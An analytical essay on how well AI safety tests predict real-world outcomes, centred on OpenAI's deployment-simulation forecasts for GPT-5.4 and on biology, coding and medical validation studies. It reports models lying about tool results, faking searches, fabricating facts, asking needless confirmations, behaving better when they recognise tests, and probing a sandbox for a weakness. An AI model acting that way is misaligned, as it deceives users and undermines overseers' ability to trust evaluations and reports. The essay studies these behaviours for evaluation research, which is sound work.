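The drug approval approach doesn't fit AI releases in several ways, the most serious being that a release has no control group. If misuse rises after a release, the cause may be a new kind of software flaw that became public that month. A developer could fix this by randomly giving half of its 20 million accounts the new model and leaving the rest on the old one for 30 days. If the rates were 0.3 and 1.5 cases per million account-months, investigators would expect 3 cases in one group and 15 in the other, a difference that is easy to notice.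 If the rates were 0.3 and 0.6, they would expect 3 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Attackers could also open new accounts until they got the new model, much as the patient representative said she would get Makena outside a trial.

Safeguards can even reverse the relationship between test scores and misuse. A drug has the same ingredients in both trials, but a developer will put stricter filters on a model that scores high on a hacking test. That model may then produce less misuse than a weaker one, and the fitted line would slope downward, as if hacking ability prevented misuse. Analysts should therefore compare releases with similar safeguards.

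There are also few model releases, and they are not independent, since successive models from one developer share training methods, filters and customers. Ten releases therefore provide less evidence than ten separate trials. A relationship that held for chatbots may fail for agents, just as a surrogate endpoint that works for one class of drugs may not work for another.

Finally, mistakes have different consequences. Accelerated approval mostly risks giving patients a drug that doesn't work and exposing them to its side effects. If an evaluation wrongly forecasts that a model won't be misused, the misuse will have happened by the time a count reveals the error. Confirming the forecast after release is reasonable for moderate harms but would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

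### What a conditional release would contain

Suppose the model in the example solves 25 of the 50 tasks. The forecast is 0.6 cases per million account-months, and the sheet allows general release below 1. But the 80% interval runs up to 1.5, so the decision could well be wrong. The institute and the developer could agree on a conditional release:

| Term | Hypothetical entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim to confirm | Fewer than 1 confirmed misuse case per million account-months under general release |
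| Named study | A 90-day count by investigators who don't know the test score, with fixed staff hours and a random sample of accounts that the filter did not flag |
| Ready before release | Protocol filed, logs set to last at least 240 days, counting method tried on the previous model |
| Deadlines | Interim count on day 30, end of count on day 90, final report on day 120 |
| Result | 44 cases or fewer in 60 million account-months confirms the claim, and 77 or more refutes it; anything between allows one 90-day extension |
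| Early end | 30 or more confirmed cases by day 30 |
| Expiry | On day 150, hacking features go back to vetted customers only, unless the institute has accepted the report or granted the extension |

A rate of exactly 1 would produce 60 cases on average. The limits of 44 and 77 allow for chance, since the 95% interval for the true rate lies just below 1 with 44 cases and just above 1 with 77. If the forecast of 0.6 is right, the study will confirm the claim about nine times in ten. If the result is still unclear after the extension, it should count as a failure, because otherwise the developer would gain from running an imprecise study.

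Filing the protocol first prevents disputes like the one Covis had with the FDA over analyses devised after the trial. The FDA has been lax about this too. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reported concerns about 3 of 24 approvals, and in two of those the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan.

The expiry date is the largest departure from the medical model. When a confirmatory study fails or never finishes, the FDA has to act to end the approval, and the drug stays on sale in the meantime. With an expiry date, permission ends unless the developer delivers the study. Unlike the company that sold Makena, the developer would not benefit from each month of delay.

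This approach doesn't work for a model with published weights, because nobody can withdraw it. It also needs someone with authority to enforce the expiry. An institute without that authority could write the terms into its testing agreement and publish them, which would at least make a broken promise visible.

### Would developers finish the study?

The drug record gives good reason to doubt that a duty to confirm will be enforced. Companies that ran late faced few consequences, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. In July 2022, 42% of outstanding confirmatory studies had either not started or had begun more than a year after approval, according to an NPR investigation cited by Healthcare Brew (2023). Even a failed trial often changed little. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* lists eight uses of drugs whose confirmatory trials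 failed. The FDA converted three of them to regular approval because other trials succeeded, and only one lost its approval because of the failure, more than 11 years after receiving it. An AI developer has the same motive to delay, and could release a new model and call the study of the old one pointless.

Much of the delay in medicine comes from work that an AI study would not need. Drug companies have to recruit patients, sometimes in several countries, and wait years for them to fall ill or recover. In the example, the people being counted already use the model and the developer already keeps logs, so the study takes four months. If the counting method has to work on the previous model before release, the developer also can't put off starting work on the study. The institute could refuse to agree to another conditional release while a report is overdue, so the developer could not avoid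 the duty by releasing a successor.

A developer is more likely to finish the study on time but do it badly, since too few investigators would find few cases, and the low count would look like confirmation. The named study therefore fixes the staff hours and samples accounts that the filter missed. Planting invented cases in the logs would also help, if the investigators had to find, say, 16 out of 20.

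Expiry will still be hard to enforce against a popular product. Covis told the FDA that withdrawing Makena would leave high-risk women without an approved treatment, and security professionals who use the model's hacking features would have a similar complaint. The developer would lose some sales, but vetted customers, who have the strongest case for access, would keep those features under the terms above. That makes it easier for officials to let the permission lapse.

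## Comparing forecasts with outcomes: OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4

OpenAI has taken one release through most of the steps in the chain. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, along with estimates of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, compares forecasts of this kind with the model's behavior after release.

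### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Most safety tests use prompts that someone chose because they are difficult, so a failure rate on them says little about how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues start from ordinary use instead:

1. Sample. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, after software has removed identifying information. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
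2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Audit. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Forecast. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grader for each one, which here means a set of instructions to GPT-5 Thinking. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Check. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

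Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time, and the old model reported that the search had failed. The new model gets the same conversation up to the request, and the grader checks whether the new model invents a result.

The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers committed to numerical forecasts before looking at the outcomes only for GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

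### What OpenAI committed to, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 5 | OpenAI publishes forecasts for the 11 content categories in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release |
| March 6 | The researchers preregister forecasts, hypotheses and a scoring rule |
| March 12–26 | Users have the conversations that will count as outcomes |
| April 20 | The researchers file new forecasts, after making the simulation more realistic |
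| April 21 | They look at the outcomes for the first time |

Williams and colleagues say they filed the March 6 plan before the release. But they also say the measurement window opened seven days after the release, which puts the release on March 5, the date on the system card and a day before the plan. The delay hardly matters, because nobody had any outcomes yet.

The April revision matters more. The filed hypotheses, categories and scoring rule stayed the same, and nobody on the team had seen the outcomes that would be used for scoring. But GPT-5.4 had been public for over six weeks, and its developers could have learned something about its behavior in other ways. The April numbers also came too late to inform the decision to release it.

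The only forecasts that could have informed that decision are close to those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). For harassment, for example, the card gives an estimate of 99.9534% of replies without a policy violation, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The later paper reports 63.4. OpenAI expected real rates to be lower than the card's estimates because the simulation left out the other safeguards around the model, but they were higher in ten of the 11 categories. The comparison is rough because the two documents give different rates even for the old model. For sexual content, GPT-5.2's rate is 59.5 in the card and 88.7 in the paper. Still, errors in the same direction in ten categories suggest that the early simulation undercounted violations.

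The card concluded that the release was unlikely to produce "very significant increases" in misbehavior. It set no threshold for "very significant", so nobody can score that claim. According to the paper, lying about tools became about three times as common.

### Scoring one category

The graders flagged 39.0 replies per 100,000 as hate, or about 273 of the 700,000. The April forecast was 25.1 per 100,000, and GPT-5.2's real rate had been 17.9. To compare the two numbers as forecasts, Williams and colleagues use the binomial negative log-likelihood (NLL):

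NLL = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

N is the number of replies, K is the number the grader flagged, and p is the forecast rate. The formula measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed the forecast, so lower scores are better. With K = 273 and N = 700,000, the simulation scores about 2,439 and the old rate about 2,481. The simulation's advantage of 42 is 0.00006 per reply.

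Neither forecast was good. A rate of 25.1 implies about 176 cases, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 30.

If a forecast is exactly zero, a single case would make the score infinite. The researchers avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K/N with (K + 0.5)/(N + 1). If 200,000 simulated replies contain no cases, the forecast becomes 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero.

OpenAI also reports a simpler measure, the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. For hate, this error is 39.0/25.1, or about 1.6, for the simulation and 2.2 for the old rate.

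The registered test averages the NLL differences over all the categories. If the simulation were no better than the old rates, each difference would be as likely to favor one side as the other. The researchers therefore flip the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, over a million in total. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favors the simulation at least as strongly as the actual average does.

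### Better on large changes, no better overall

Here are seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, April forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error of the old rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
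| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for lying about tools is the study's best result. The rate rose threefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the rise almost exactly. Anyone who had assumed that the two models would behave alike would have missed it.

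Williams and colleagues emphasize whether a rate rises or falls, which may be what a developer most needs to know. To predict this, they compare the old and new models' simulated rates on the same old conversations, so a fault that lowers both rates by the same proportion doesn't change the predicted direction. They evaluate this method against OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which are built from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests did so in 7 of 13.

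That gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective analyses. For the GPT-5.4 release alone, with small changes included, both methods predicted seven of nine directions correctly.

Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It had the lower NLL in 11 categories, but its average NLL was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues note that it had the smaller multiplicative error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This fairly describes where the method helps, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and selecting the ones that did guarantees that the old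 rate predicts poorly in them.

OpenAI also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5 for both.

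The scoring rule also had a large effect on the overall result. Williams and colleagues write that they care mainly about large multiplicative errors, but the average NLL gives most of its weight to common behaviors. Fabricated facts, at over 300 cases per 100,000, count so heavily that excluding them would have made the average favor the simulation. An evaluator who cares as much about rare categories as common ones should choose a rule that scores the ratio between forecast and observed rates, and test it on old data before registering it.

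### Two mistakes found after the outcomes

When the researchers analyzed the outcomes, they found two errors in what they had registered. They had miscalculated the rates implied by the Challenging Prompts, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors made the simulation's rivals look worse than they were. Williams and colleagues corrected them and published the results at each stage, where "wins" are categories in which the simulation had the lower NLL:

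| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 6 forecasts | 11 wins of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 wins of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | 12 wins of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 wins of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 wins of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 wins of 9, p = 0.047 |

The whole change from 0.20 to 0.66 comes from mistyping GPT-5.4's rate as 74 instead of 322. The error made the previous rate look like a very bad forecast when it was a good one.

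Williams and colleagues say that the final p = 0.047 doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, made without six weeks of further work on the simulation, did not clearly beat either rival. Readers can see this only because the researchers had filed dated versions. If they had published just the last row, the result would have looked like a modest success on one of two tests. Other evaluators should have a second person check every number in the plan against its source before filing. That check would have caught the typing error in this study in minutes.

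### Where the largest miss came from

In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, or about three in 200,000, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

The forecasts could have been wrong because GPT-5.4's users asked for different things than GPT-5.2's users did, or because the simulated environment differed from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were then the same in the simulation and in real use, so any remaining gap between the two rates came from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest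 remaining error would have been about 2.5×. They suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, and say they have since fixed it. They will need data from another release to check whether the fix worked.

OpenAI could have run part of this check before the release by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2 itself. For harassment, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6, against 56.0 in real use. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion gives about 54, much closer to the real 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the same adjustment helps in only four of the nine content categories with published figures, so the check is better used as a warning than as a correction.

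Forecasts can also be wrong because people's use of a model changes during its release. Williams and colleagues found that in a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions. The researchers now think that sampling only the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

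Agents are harder to simulate because their behavior depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be reckless. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent. When this model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge identified the real session only about half the time. When the model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of cases.

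This makes it more plausible that forecasts for agents can work, but the paper doesn't show that they do. It gives forecasts for internal use of the next model, GPT-5.5, but not the actual rates. Some agent failures may also depend on details that a simulator would have to invent, such as the real weakness that the OpenAI model found after searching its sandbox for an hour.

### Turning old test scores into rates

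The Challenging Prompts tests produce a failure rate on difficult prompts, and Williams and colleagues needed a rate in real use. For each category they fitted a line to the three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

For hate, the data are:

| Model | Failures on the test | Cases per 100,000 real replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
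| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 18.6 estimated, 39.0 observed |

The slope α is only about 0.16 because GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-5 on the test but worse in real use. The estimate therefore barely changed when the failure rate on the test nearly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

This is a sensible way to turn a score into a forecast, and an institute with several past releases could do the same. But a line has two parameters, so fitting one to three points gives almost no information about how well it fits. For extremism, no model had failed any test prompt, so the line was fitted to smoothed zeros. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 11.4. The simulation's advantage over the older tests comes largely from fragile estimates like these. A fairer comparison would have pooled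 the categories in the older tests, so that the estimate for each category also used data from the others.

### Tests that a model can recognize

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, forecasts of misbehavior based on that test will be too low. Suppose it misbehaves in 50 of every 100,000 real replies but in only 5 of every 100,000 when it suspects a test. Even a test with representative prompts would underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten. Evaluators could use past releases to correct for a constant bias, but not for one that grows as models get better at recognizing tests.

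Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in the simulation and in ordinary tests. They counted how often another copy of GPT-5.2 classified a conversation as a test. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", for statements that it was being evaluated and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will check its work.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
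| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the model classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an evaluation of its behavior | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% on tests of scheming and cheating |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. In real use, the conversations that the copy labeled as tests were mostly people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

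The rates in the simulation are slightly lower than those in real use, which is surprising because the simulation is the artificial setting. A commenter on a forum summary of the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that these events are more common in real use.

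These results are good evidence that replayed conversations don't look like tests to GPT-5.2. A more capable model might detect other cues, such as earlier replies that aren't in its own style. Developers should therefore repeat the measurement for each new model, which takes little extra work because the replayed conversations already exist.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed that researchers could publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior in 19 categories with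 OpenAI's rates from real use.

The results were useful for rough comparisons. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at a rate similar to the real one, even though the users wrote their messages before anyone knew of the behavior. In the main study of three models, the average multiplicative error was 2.4× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

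Single forecasts can be far off. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would be compatible with a real rate of anything from 1 to 110. They also found that errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× over all the misalignment categories, unless a few huge misses dominate one average and not the other. Either way, old chats are a poor guide to how agents will behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a greeting.

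Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, which the graders use to detect deception. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of those models also appear in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts how models behave in real use, because nobody published real rates for the other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework". Using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the order, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

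### OpenAI on both sides of the comparison

OpenAI built the model, wrote the policies, ran the simulation, graded the outcomes and published the comparison. Its researchers reported mistakes that had favored them, which is a good reason to trust their honesty. Even so, GPT-5 graded both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any error it made on both sides would not show up in the comparison. The study can show only that replayed conversations predict GPT-5's labels for real conversations.

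OpenAI says it had validated the graders earlier, but they can still fail, especially when they infer intent from the chain of thought. One test had seemed to show that GPT-5.4's reasoning was harder to monitor. In April 2026 OpenAI revised its system card and attributed much of the change to a monitor and a grader that applied different criteria for misconduct. An outside institute could check a sample of the labels by hand, on OpenAI's premises if necessary. It could also choose the categories for the next forecast, which would prevent a developer from tracking only what it predicts well.

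The outcomes also cover only part of the model's use, because the researchers left out temporary chats, Enterprise customers, the API, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People who plan to misuse a model have good reasons to prefer some of these, so the rates are probably a decent estimate for ordinary chats but could be badly wrong for deliberate misuse. A grader that looks at one reply also can't recognize an attacker who splits a task across several conversations, so the method couldn't replace the investigators in the hacking example.

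The test also wrongly treats the forecasts for the 20 categories as statistically independent. The categories come from one release and went through the same software, so a single fault can spoil several forecasts at once. Only further releases would show whether the method works in general, and each one adds a single case.

Finally, the method gives little information about rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times. Their only evidence for that is that the audit, run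 on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking, which was unusually common.

A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. If investigators could identify the riskiest 1% of conversations, 100,000 samples from that group would include as many of them as ten million samples from all conversations. This method helps only with requests that people already make. Users of GPT-5.2 had little reason to ask for things that only GPT-5.4 could do, so their conversations contain few of the requests that matter most when a new model has a new dangerous ability.

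## What other studies comparing AI tests with outcomes have found

OpenAI had records of real chats to compare with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. Researchers who want to know whether a model helps people in a laboratory, or writes code that a software project would accept, usually have to produce the outcome data themselves. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this for biology, software, medicine and interviewing.

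Some of these studies pair a test with an outcome for the same model and the same ability. Others only contrast models' high scores on a test with their weaker results on something different. Such a contrast can show that a high score doesn't guarantee a good result, but not whether a higher score would have led to a better one.

### Biology benchmarks and 153 novices

By mid-2025, language models were beating experts on biology benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties averaged 22.1%. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

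Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices got such help in practice. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Random assignment gave 77 participants access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The researchers chose the models for their scores on benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and used versions without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

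The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Too few people finished for this to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in that group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the registered result because they devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

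The trial provides only a contrast with the benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand. Participants with AI had trouble with the DNA task because the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

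Participants could also switch between models, and two new ones became available during the study, so the trial produced one overall result instead of one per model. Testing whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory would require several groups, each using a model with a different score. If 5% of novices succeed with a weaker model and 10% with a stronger one, researchers would need more than 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

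### What the experts had forecast

The same trial does pair a forecast with an outcome, although the forecast came from people, not a test. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

Their estimate for the internet group implied about nine successes. There were five, a difference that could be due to chance. For the AI group they expected about 21 successes and there were four, which chance can hardly explain. They had a fair idea of how hard the work was for novices but greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

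However, that forecast is consistent with the trial's results only when stated as a ratio. The forecasters expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. They also expected it to add 15 percentage points, which is above the interval for the difference (roughly −9 to +6 points). An evaluator who forecasts how much AI will help novices should therefore say in advance whether the forecast is of a ratio or a difference.

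Hong and colleagues had been even more optimistic. They planned the size of the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which made it too small. They also had to change one criterion, lowering the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original. They reported this change, which they made after the laboratory work had ended but before they knew who was in which group.

The outcome still falls short of real harm, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

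### Faster programmers and mergeable code

Many coding benchmarks give a model a real bug report and count its fix as correct if the code passes automated tests. METR has studied whether AI speeds up programmers and whether a project's maintainers would accept its code, two outcomes that people might expect to follow from high scores.

In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

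After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. That is a good reason not to use people's own impressions as the outcome in a validity study, at least for speed.

In its trial, METR timed people who used the model as a tool, whereas coding benchmarks usually have a model work alone on a self-contained problem. The trial became outdated quickly. METR started another round in August 2025 with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that programmers who had returned from the original trial were taking about 18% less time with AI. Newly recruited programmers were taking about 4% less, and both confidence intervals included zero.

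METR did not trust these new estimates either. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the new estimates may be too low.

METR's study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written code is much closer to a true pair, since the automated tests and the maintainers judged the same code. In the version published in March 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They also reviewed, without knowing it, human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used that figure to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed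 the automated tests.

In an earlier, smaller study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38% of 18 tasks, and none of the changes METR reviewed was ready to use. Code can pass the tests and still break something else, lack documentation or be hard to maintain.

If maintainers always rejected half of the changes that pass the benchmark, evaluators could halve the benchmark score to correct it. METR found weaker evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the benchmark score. If so, the correction would have to change with each generation of models. The comparison also puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because they could not revise their code after the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer could.

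This is evidence of concurrent validity only, because the maintainers gave their opinions on finished code. They also had nothing at stake when they said what they would do, so the rate of later reverts would be a better outcome.

### The medical study of 300,000 calls

*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example of the evaluation gap, may not be one. Its abstract reports no benchmark scores, and its 300,000 "real" interactions were probably not with patients.

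The study covers an AI agent from the company Hippocratic AI that phones patients to follow up on their care, explain things and handle administrative work, but does not diagnose. The company had 6,234 licensed clinicians, mostly nurses, evaluate over 307,000 calls with four successive versions of the agent. Nurses reviewed flagged calls, and physicians settled the difficult ones. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% in the next three.

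Hippocratic AI has given conflicting descriptions of the calls. Its announcement of the latest of those versions quotes its chief executive as saying that hired clinicians made 307,038 "test calls", which he counts separately from 1.85 million patient calls. But a summary on the company's *Clinical Research* page refers to more than 307,000 "real patient calls". The announcement is more likely to be right, because the abstract describes the method as an extension of red teaming. If so, the 307,000 calls were a very large test before release, and the study has no outcome to compare it with.

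The company also used the errors that clinicians found to improve the next version, so the rising scores partly reflect tuning to the test.

Hippocratic AI has data on real use. Between the last two versions, patients' average satisfaction rose from 8.72 to 8.95 out of 10, while correct advice on test calls rose from 98.75% to 99.38%. But two versions are too few to establish a relationship between the test results and satisfaction, and a patient may be very satisfied with wrong advice.

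*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's staff, reports error rates from audits of live patient calls with the next version. The rates were 0.01% both for questions about medications and for questions about laboratory results and vital signs, and 0.07% for passing a call to a human. The main model's error rates on its own were 1.5% to 7.4% on these tasks, and the company attributes the improvement to more than 30 other models that check its work. These audits measure outcomes, but their results can't be paired with the 99.38%, which concerns an earlier version and a broader measure.

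This company could easily produce a true pair of test and live results by having its clinicians apply the same review to a random sample of live calls handled by the version they had just tested. If 0.62% of calls went wrong, as the last test implied, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 62 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 25% of its true value.

Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest why medical benchmarks might poorly predict performance on such calls. Benchmark questions arrive as clean text, but on the phone the software may mishear a drug name, swap two digits in a blood pressure reading, or mistake a background television for the patient. They argue that many apparent reasoning errors begin this way. This explanation is plausible, but their company sells a remedy for the problem.

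Studies with real patients have so far been much smaller. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, which researchers had earlier tested on simulated patients, talked to 100 real ones. A physician watched every conversation live and could step in. The researchers report that physicians seldom intervene in studies like theirs, but none of the 100 patients needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognize an emergency. Even if there had been no serious errors in 100 conversations, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%.

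### Simulated people and real ones

The clearest example of a true pair comes from market research and social science, where companies now use AI to interview people. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to play the person being interviewed. They give each simulated person a short biography, memories, and traits such as talkativeness or willingness to share sensitive information.

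Ivey and colleagues then ran the same AI interviewers on simulated and real people. Each of the five interviewers covered three topics (weight management, Asian American politics, and the use of AI at work), making 15 pairs of studies. Each human study had 30 paid participants, 450 in total. For every pair, they compared 12 measures, such as how much relevant material the interviewer obtained and how many leading questions it asked.

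The average correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the simulation ordered and spaced the 15 studies perfectly. The correlation was at least 0.74 for ten of the 12 measures. The other two were participants' overall experience (0.67) and their comfort (0.60), and the simulation underestimated both experience and comfort.

Only those two weaker measures used the participants' own ratings for the human results. For eight of the others, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro graded both the simulated and the human interviews. Shared grading can't fully explain the high correlations, because the remaining two measures, the number of turns and the length of answers, are simple counts, and they also agreed well between simulated and human interviews. Ivey and colleagues also found that Gemini agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each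 other.

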